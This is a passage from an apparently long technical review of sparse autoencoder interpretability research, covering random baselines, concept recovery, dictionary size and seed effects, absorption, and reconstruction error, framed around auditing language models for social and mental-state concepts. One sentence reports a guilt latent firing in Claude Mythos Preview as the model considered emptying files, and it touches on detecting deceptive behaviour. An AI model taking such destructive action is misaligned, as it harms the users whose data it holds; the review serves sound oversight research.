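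High entropy alone proves little, since the noise control had the highest entropy. One trained latent also fired on a wide variety of tokens, but its label described punctuation and grammar. A latent for "sad", "gloomy", "miserable" and "unhappy" would also score fairly high, though it would be little more than a list of synonyms, and trained embeddings alone might group those words. The team describes the measure as preliminary.

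They also don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn. They studied one family of models and used one language model to write the labels. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the labelling method partly explained them. That seems right, but auditors label their own latents with similar methods, so they have the same problem.

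### Recovery of known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts to compare with the dictionary. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 "concepts", each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation contained about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the right number of latents and level of sparsity, then checked whether each concept's direction closely matched a latent's.

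In the more realistic version of the test, some concepts were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the 3,200 concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which gives each latent its own firing threshold) and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most common. If real dictionaries behave similarly, an auditor is more likely to find a latent for anger than one for a rare concept such as resentment of a sibling's success.

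Rarity wasn't the only reason concepts were missed. When all 3,200 concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three while explaining about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while recovering almost none of the real concepts.

### How realistic is the artificial data?

Korznikov and colleagues left out correlations between concepts, and argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. But their test may be harder than real models in one respect, because it has only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 19 other active concepts of similar strength add noise of about √19 × 0.1 = 0.44 to a signal of 1. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the same number of active concepts would add noise of about 0.09. Nobody knows how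 many concepts are active in Gemma at once, so the 7–9% figure is a reason for caution about reconstruction scores, not an estimate of how much a real dictionary misses.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a larger artificial test, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Some concepts tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one is present, as grief might require sadness. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents because the researchers think dictionaries for real models also have fewer latents than there are concepts. The best design, Matryoshka, detected concepts with an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the right answers.

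These dictionaries did much better than 7–9%, though the scores measure different things. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same data, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two teams measured recovery differently and may also have trained their dictionaries differently, so neither ranking reliably shows which design an auditor should use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say nobody knows how to choose a realistic number of concepts or realistic strengths for their correlations. They treat the benchmark as a minimum test, because a design that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

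Another study using artificial data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), provides some evidence that training a dictionary finds real structure. The researchers used a trained TopK dictionary as the starting point for a slower dictionary-learning method. Its initial match with the true directions was 0.87, compared with 0.30 for a random dictionary. The trained dictionary reached 0.94 after five rounds of further training, while the random one needed about 50. The advantage was smaller for two other designs, and the test involved relatively few concepts.

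### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines in which training could change only some of the parts:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps the random direction it started with, but the encoder can still learn when the latent should fire.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, a latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
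- In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random pattern in the activations, and training adjusts only its threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

The baselines scored close to the fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability here is the labels' average score on a detection test. Sparse probing tests whether the single best latent can detect a chosen concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

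These figures compare the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test. The table gives results for one design, BatchTopK, averaged over three runs.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
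| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder was nearly as good at probing but much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder was the reverse. The trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing, across two designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama 3 8B. Each dictionary had only three runs, so the other 19 comparisons don't show that the trained SAE and the baseline were equal.

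The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. In both decoder baselines, the encoder learns freely, and it determines where a latent fires and therefore what label the latent gets. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot about directions. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept orthogonal to that start. The team then raised the minimum similarity to the start from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a concept. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, which is stronger evidence that the tests don't depend much on learned directions.

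The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for a search that relies on labels, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its latents having label scores above 0.7. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, that rate would still leave an auditor with about 22,000 readable latents with random firing patterns. One label from the baselines was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would look like a discovery in a search for social concepts.

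These baselines test something different from what Heap and colleagues' random networks test. Gemma is fully trained here, so even a random pattern in its activations may respond to something the model has learned. If a baseline scores well, a good score is weak evidence that training the dictionary found the direction the model itself uses, though the model may still have the concept.

### Are the tests too insensitive?

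Some of the similarity between the baselines and the trained SAEs may come from weak tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated standard evaluations of a single Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. For probing with one latent, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although averaging over three runs makes it somewhat more reliable. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, had a threshold of only 0.004, so it would be better for comparing trained dictionaries with random ones.

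Chanin found that, on artificial data, probing scores tend to rise with the share of true structure a dictionary recovers. This relationship mostly disappeared or reversed for concepts that the dictionary was too small to track, as it should. But a dictionary can score almost perfectly even if it matches the true directions only moderately well. Probing with 16 latents was more than 99% accurate for almost every trained dictionary, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

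The editing scores can also mislead because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing succeeds at the second. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but it still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE. In the later of the two Gemma layers, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the near-tie there probably means that none of them could edit much.

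### What steering adds

Steering can rule out the simplest explanation for a readable latent, that it merely reflects words in the input. A random network can't write a sad story whatever an auditor adds to its activations. If raising a "sadness" latent makes a trained model write about loss in an unrelated conversation, the model must have learned some connection between the latent's direction and sad text. If the model only repeats the word "sad", the latent may represent just the word.

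The soft-frozen decoder's success at editing doesn't contradict this, because the editing test involves learning which combination of latents to change. Many imperfect directions can add up to a useful edit even if none of them represents a concept by itself. An auditor testing one latent should steer with it alone and compare the result with that of steering along random directions of the same length. Shu, Singh and ElSherief used a similar control in their study of emotions and found that steering random latents had no effect.

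### A control for social concepts

An auditor searching for social concepts should train a second dictionary on a randomised copy of the model, using the same text, layer, settings and labeller. A copy with all its weights randomised shows what the text and architecture can produce without any learning. Another copy that keeps the trained embeddings shows how much comes from what the model learned about individual tokens.

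If the labeller gives social labels to 900 latents in the real dictionary and 700 in the random one, the 900 are poor evidence that the model has learned much about people. Subtracting 700 wouldn't identify which latents to trust. The auditor can instead run the same passages through both models and check whether each social latent has a counterpart in the random dictionary that fires on nearly the same tokens. If it does, the words alone are enough to explain the latent, so it isn't evidence that the model has the concept, though the model may still have it.

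The latents without a counterpart need two more tests. The auditor should check that they fire on passages that convey the concept without its usual words, and not on passages that use those words in another sense. Steering with each latent, and with random directions for comparison, then shows whether the latent is linked to the concept in the model's output. Labelling a frozen-encoder dictionary for the real model would also help. If it yields about as many convincing social latents as the original dictionary, the auditor can report that the model's activations contain social information, but not that the dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

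## How dictionary size, training data and random seed change what is found

A dictionary trained on a network with random weights can contain convincing latents for concepts the network never learned. A dictionary can also miss concepts that a model does represent, and which ones it misses depends on its size, training text and random seed.

### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues checked how well their dictionaries covered concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet had clearly learned. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled these latents, and a person judged whether any of the labels picked out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, was barely specific enough to count, while one that only gave Feynman as an example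 of such physicists was not.

The model could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be a little higher, since a borough's latent could have ranked sixth or had a poor label. Because the model could list all the boroughs, the gaps were in the dictionary or the search.

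Coverage determines how much an auditor can learn from an empty result. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents embarrassment, and the dictionary has latents for 60% of such concepts when the model represents them. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model represents embarrassment falls to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

With coverage of only 10%, it falls to 0.47, so the search has told the auditor almost nothing.

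### How common a concept has to be

To find out which concepts get latents, the team took 100–200 one-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They checked whether each concept had a latent and how often its word appeared in a sample of text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

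The threshold was similar in all four categories and depended on the size of the dictionary. A concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of alive latents)

The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries and to a much larger imaginary one.

| Total latents | Alive latents | Rarest concept with about an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
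| 1 million | 1 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |
| 2.9 billion (imaginary) | 1 billion | Once in 1 billion tokens |

The last row assumes that 65% of the latents are dead, as in the largest real dictionary. The dictionary in that row would also take far more text to train. If a concept must appear 1,000 times in the training text before an SAE forms a latent for it, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a trillion tokens of text.

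The rule is harder to apply to social concepts. A word search can count mentions of tin or Lisbon, although it miscounts the metal lead because "lead" is also a verb. It can't count scenes in which someone pretends to like a present, but an auditor could ask a language model to look for them in a large sample and use the count as a rough frequency. If such a scene turns up about once in 100 million tokens, even the largest of these dictionaries would probably have no latent for it.

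A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together specify New York City. A model might similarly represent a jealous brother through separate latents for jealousy and siblings. An auditor who searches the labels for "sibling rivalry" would find nothing, but could notice the combination by running passages about rival siblings through the model. That requires thinking of sibling rivalry first, so a combination is much harder to discover by chance than a single latent.

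### Splitting, absorption and composition

A larger dictionary covers more concepts, but it also changes the latents that a smaller one already had. One such change is splitting, where several narrower latents replace a general one. The smallest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. A latent for sadness could similarly split into latents for bereavement, homesickness and disappointment. An auditor would then find no latent for sadness in general, even if the model uses that concept. The number of latents about sadness would also be a poor measure of how important the concept is in the model, because it depends on the size of the dictionary.

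In absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on particular cases that have latents of their own. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope latent that seems to detect words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. When the team switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had much effect. The first-letter information was still in the model, but in a latent that an auditor would not associate with spelling.

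*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a social example of the effect of dictionary size, from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. An auditor who used the general latent from the larger dictionary to study female characters would miss Lily and Sue.

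Absorption happens because it reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose the directions for sadness and grief are at right angles, and every grieving character is also sad. On a token about grief, both have strength 1, so the activation is (1, 1). If one latent represents sadness and another represents grief, each fires at 1 and the penalty is 2λ. But a grief latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the activation alone by firing at 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a sadness latent that fires on other kinds of sadness but not on grief.

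Chanin and colleagues confirmed this cause with four artificial concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could appear only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. The two unrelated concepts were unaffected. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

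Many social concepts are nested in this way. Every white lie is a deception, for example, and every snub is a slight. A latent labelled "deception" may miss the common kinds of deception, because these are the most likely to have their own latents. The researchers warn against assuming that a latent fully tracks bias or deceptive behaviour.

In composition, a single latent represents a combination of concepts that the model may represent separately. For example, a small dictionary might have latents for anger, fear and joy and for mothers, fathers and children, so that two latents fire for an angry father. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so only one has to fire. Before reporting that the model has a stereotype about fathers, an auditor who finds "angry fathers" in the labels should look for "angry mothers" and "angry children", and check whether the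 latent's direction is close to the sum of a direction for anger and a direction for fathers.

### No dictionary size gives the true list

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's true concepts. They mainly used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its members can't be broken down further.

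One test of completeness added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it represented something the smaller dictionary had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with a dictionary half the size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the average error rose by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary but only 0.29 in the larger one, so the smaller dictionary had missed the phrase.

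The team trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents to test whether latents can be broken down. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 components. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

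The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein, so the model could still have a separate concept of him. The experiment does show that whether an auditor finds a person or a handful of attributes depends partly on dictionary size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In an open search, nobody knows in advance how general the interesting concept will be, so it makes more sense to examine dictionaries of several sizes side by side.

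### What changes with the random seed

An SAE's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, using the same model and the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity, once by comparing encoder directions and once by comparing decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

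For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents across training runs. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries of 32,000 latents shared 42%. The researchers then trained nine dictionaries for Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some had accurate labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

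Rarely active latents were the least likely to reappear, and larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones. Both results are bad for a search for unusual social concepts, which needs a large dictionary and looks for rare latents. Longer training increased the overlap. The older L1 penalty did too, but two dictionaries trained with it can agree because they share the same distortion. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of them are weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

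Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they computed

reappearance rate = (other dictionaries with a matching latent) / 95

where a match is a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, and most latents reappeared in nearly all the dictionaries or in almost none. The smaller dictionaries and the simpler matching rule may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

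The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of dictionaries, mostly seemed unimportant. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and 39% of their labels mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11%. Removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But these effects were averaged over ordinary text. A latent for a character's hidden motive could be decisive in a few passages and barely change the average, so instability alone isn't a good reason for an auditor to discard a latent.

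An unstable latent can also be one of several ways to describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one dictionary has latents for guilt, shame and embarrassment at right angles to each other, and another has a latent that mixes all three equally. The mixed latent's cosine similarity with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as unmatched even though it lies in the space they span. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but that as a group they occupied much the same region. An auditor could therefore have good evidence that a model represents self-conscious emotions without knowing whether it separates guilt from shame.

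Training more dictionaries helps to fill the gaps. If each run has a probability p of finding a concept, the probability that at least one of k runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.3, five runs raise the probability of finding the concept from 30% to 83%. But if the concept is too rare for a dictionary of that size, p is close to zero and more runs hardly help. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many runs and built new dictionaries from the ones that reappeared most often. These dictionaries were more stable and, after brief further training, reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. They would suit an auditor who wants reliable latents, but selecting for reappearance removes many of the rare latents that an open search is often meant to find.

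### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once. In the main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest contained the first 2,048 latents, the next contained the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each had to reconstruct the activation x without using any later latents. Leaving out a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is

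loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

where each x̂ is the reconstruction from that many latents.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the sadness latent is among the first 2,048 and the grief latent comes later. On a token about grief, the activation is again (1, 1). If the sadness latent fires, the smallest dictionary leaves a squared error of 1. If it does not fire because the grief latent also represents sadness, the error is 2. Training therefore favours a sadness latent that also fires on grief.

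The team measured the gain by testing how well latents tracked the first letter of a word. The table compares the Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, each averaging 40 active latents per token.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for one first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and a latent for female words that fired on both names.

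The improvement is large, but first letters are a simple category, and nobody knows how much absorption remains for deception or jealousy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that Matryoshka training missed most rare concepts in artificial data, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. A Matryoshka dictionary should give an auditor more dependable general latents, but not a complete list of the model's concepts.

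### Dictionaries trained on longer stretches of text

All these dictionaries reconstruct activations one token at a time, so they also need latents for punctuation, spelling and the likely next word. A mental state may affect each token's activations only weakly but persist through a whole reply. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) therefore averages the activations over a complete turn of a conversation and trains an ordinary SAE on the averages.

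Suppose a speaker is nervous throughout a 100-token reply, with a strength of 0.5 on every token, and one token also has a punctuation concept at strength 5. The punctuation is ten times as strong on that token, but averaged over the reply it is only 0.05, while the nervousness is still 0.5. An SAE trained on these averages that can use only a few latents is therefore more likely to represent the nervousness.

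In one example, Der and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B on a recorded chat in which an assistant had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged dictionary had active latents for incorrect answers to such puzzles and for confidently stating false facts. The most active latents in the ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, and none of them concerned the error. The researchers chose this example for its clear contrast, so it doesn't show how often averaging helps. It also doesn't show that Qwen2.5 recognised the error, since the latents may fire on correct answers too.

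Wang, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary documents in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Qwen3.5 9B on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk design reconstructs a chunk's average activation. Cross-Chunk uses one chunk to predict the average activation of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which favours information the two share, such as their subject. Joint-Chunk does both.

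The team sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary and used a language model to classify each latent as a meaningful concept or only a surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase. The model classified 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents as meaningful, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. An auditor who reads latents at random would therefore find about twice as many meaningful ones in the Mean-Chunk dictionary.

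The researchers also tested how well latents detect backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. They chose the best latent in each dictionary, then rewrote passages to keep the change of plan but remove cue words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the latents from two token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%. On the original passages, one of the token-level dictionaries did best, so its latent seems to have depended on the cue words.

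Wang and colleagues tested reasoning, document retrieval and subject classification, so the advantage for mental states is still a guess. Averaging can also hide brief or mixed emotions. A guilt signal of strength 5 on two tokens out of 100 falls to 0.1 in the average, and the average of a chunk with one cheerful and one miserable character may describe neither. Token-level latents can show where a concept appears, as the guilt latent in Claude Mythos Preview did when the model considered emptying the files. Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE in which half of the latents learn to reconstruct the averages and the full set reconstructs single tokens. It did almost as well on each task as a dictionary trained only for that task, so an auditor may be able to use one dictionary for both.

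### When people are rare in the training text

Training minimizes the average error over all tokens, so rare concepts have little influence on what the dictionary learns. Suppose jealousy has strength 2 but appears on only one token in 10 million. Without a latent for it, the average squared error rises by at most 2²/10,000,000 = 0.0000004. For a formatting concept of the same strength that appears on 5% of tokens, the same limit is 0.2, which is 500,000 times larger. The SAE will therefore use a spare latent for formatting, and jealousy will probably remain in the reconstruction error.

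Suppose jealousy appears once in 2 million tokens of general web text but once in 200 million tokens of technical manuals. Under the frequency rule, a dictionary with 12 million alive latents would probably have a latent for jealousy if its training text came from the web, but not if it came from the manuals.

This prediction assumes that a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text is what matters. Templeton and colleagues couldn't test this because their dictionaries' text closely resembled the text Claude 3 Sonnet had learned from. A concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other, and the model may represent rare concepts less clearly. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train two dictionaries of the same size on one model, using more social text for one than for the other. If latents for jealousy and embarrassment appear only in the dictionary trained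 on more social text, the other dictionary missed them because of its training data.

Adding novels and conversations to the training data is therefore a sensible precaution, but the text should also suit the model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite evidence that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to a model, and that dictionaries trained on text the model wrote itself agree better across seeds. But a model that seldom writes about people will produce few examples of the concepts the auditor wants to find. The auditor could prompt the model to continue stories and conversations, train one dictionary on those continuations and another on the model's usual output, and search both.

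## What the dictionary leaves unreconstructed

A dictionary of any size, trained on any text, reconstructs each activation x only approximately, as x̂. Researchers also call the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, the residue or dark matter. A concept without a latent may end up in this error, where an auditor who reads only latents will miss it.

### How researchers measure the residue

The most common measure is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained:

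unexplained share = Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Here Var adds up the variances of all the dimensions.

Researchers can also put the reconstruction in place of the activation and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They measure this with the model's loss, L, which is higher when predictions are worse, and compare the rise with the rise from wiping out the activation:

loss recovered = 1 − (L reconstructed − L normal) / (L wiped − L normal)

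Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 2.5 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activation. If replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 12, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss. Some researchers replace the activation with its average value instead. If that raises the loss only to 7, the same dictionary recovers 90%.

The compute-equivalent loss compares the weakened model with models trained using less compute. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, according to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025). A dictionary with this result could still recover 95% of the loss, because late in training a lot of extra compute lowers the loss only a little.

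Shi and colleagues collect four published figures and warn that they don't estimate the same quantity.

| Model | What the figure counts | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of the activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance of the activations | 18.6% even with unlimited latents, by extrapolation |
| An 18-layer model | Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | 39% |
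| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts the researchers tried to explain | About three-quarters |

The third figure comes from a transcoder that spans several layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 63% of the weighted paths ran through the residue. Part of the improvement may come from shorter paths, which have fewer chances to pass through it. The last figure depends on which explanations the researchers considered satisfying.

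The share of variance a dictionary leaves unexplained is a poor guide to how much the residue matters for behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split the representation of each concept into a small part, made of directions that strongly affect the model's later words, and a remainder. The small part held 6–7% of the variance. When the team swapped it for the small part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A dictionary could therefore explain 90% of the variance and still miss the small part, although the experiment doesn't show that dictionaries do miss it. Shi and colleagues found no replication of the experiment.

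A dictionary can also devote many latents to a direction that has little effect on the output. In another cited study, a dictionary used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, although disturbing that direction had no effect on the output beyond the first token.

### Predicting the residue from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the unreconstructed part of the activations follows a pattern. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations from ordinary text.

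Suppose an activation is (3, 2), where the second number is the strength of embarrassment. The dictionary has no latent for embarrassment and returns (2.5, 0), so the residue is (0.5, 2). The 2 is easy to predict because it is the second number of the activation. The 0.5 comes from other latents firing too weakly, and its size may depend on the activation in a complicated way. A linear formula should therefore predict missing concepts well and many other errors badly.

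The researchers used 150,000 of the activations to find the matrix B and offset b that best predict the residue:

ê = Bx + b

They call ê the linear error and the rest, e − ê, the nonlinear error. They scored the prediction on the remaining activations with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries, which they summarize as predicting about half of the error vector. Dictionaries with more latents, or more active latents, had lower scores, as expected if those dictionaries miss fewer concepts.

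A separate regression predicted only the squared length of the residue, ‖e‖², which measures how badly the dictionary reconstructs the activation at a token. Its R² ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, and the researchers report more than 90% in their summary. In most layers, the activation predicted ‖e‖² far better than the token's identity, the number of active latents or the model's loss did.

"About half" is easy to misread. Engels and colleagues averaged R² over the dimensions, and Shi and colleagues point out that this average needn't equal the share of the total error that the formula explains. Suppose the error has variance 9 in one dimension and 1 in another, and the formula predicts them with an R² of 0.2 and 0.8. The average R² is 0.5, but the formula explains only 2.6 of the total variance of 10, or 26%.

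The formula might also have been correcting for shrinkage, since the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

### What the two kinds of error contain

Engels and colleagues tested whether the split is meaningful by training a new SAE on each kind of error from one Gemma dictionary. The SAE for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59%, and its latents' labels scored about 5 percentage points lower. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation. The researchers infer that nonlinear error contains fewer concepts that a larger dictionary could learn. They are probably right, but the differences are modest, and the second SAE,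 which explains 41% of the variance in nonlinear error, may well be finding some concepts there.

Nonlinear error also matters to the model's predictions. When the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much of the total error they had restored.

Larger dictionaries mainly reduced the linear error. When the number of active latents was held fixed, the nonlinear error in the middle layers of the two Gemma models stayed about the same as dictionaries grew. Elsewhere it fell slightly. A slower method of choosing the firing strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The researchers conclude that making dictionaries bigger may not be the best way to explain more of a model.

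Large and small dictionaries reconstructed the same passages badly. For Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant predicted a large dictionary's error fairly well, though less well when the sizes were far apart. An auditor could therefore use a small dictionary to check whether passages about feelings have unusually large errors. If they do, a larger dictionary will probably reconstruct them badly too. The size of the error doesn't show which concept is missing, and missing a weak concept may hardly change it.

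### Later work on the split

Shi and colleagues accept that the residue has a predictable structure but narrow what follows from it. A linear formula can predict part of the residue without that part being a set of readable concepts, and the rest is "nonlinear" only in the sense that this formula failed to predict it. The floor of 18.6% for Gemma 2 9B is also an extrapolation. It comes from fitting

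unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. Nobody has shown that the remaining 18.6% is out of reach for every method.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a reason why training can leave a concept in the residue. If the concept varies widely while each existing latent is off, no small change to one of those latents lowers the loss, so training can settle without the concept. The study also took a dictionary trained on web text and tested it on other datasets. The clearest signs of missing structure were in computer code, where latents for web-text formatting responded to whitespace. A dictionary that works well on its training text may therefore leave useful structure in the residue on another kind of text.

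### Dictionaries trained on clinical text

O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce the unreconstructed part of the activations by training SAEs only on medical text. They trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers, or about 50 million tokens. At all levels of sparsity, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, and they also recovered more of the model's loss.

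The published examples suggest what the extra capacity was used for. The clinical dictionaries had latents for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the ear. The Gemma Scope latents that fired on medical text included ones for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

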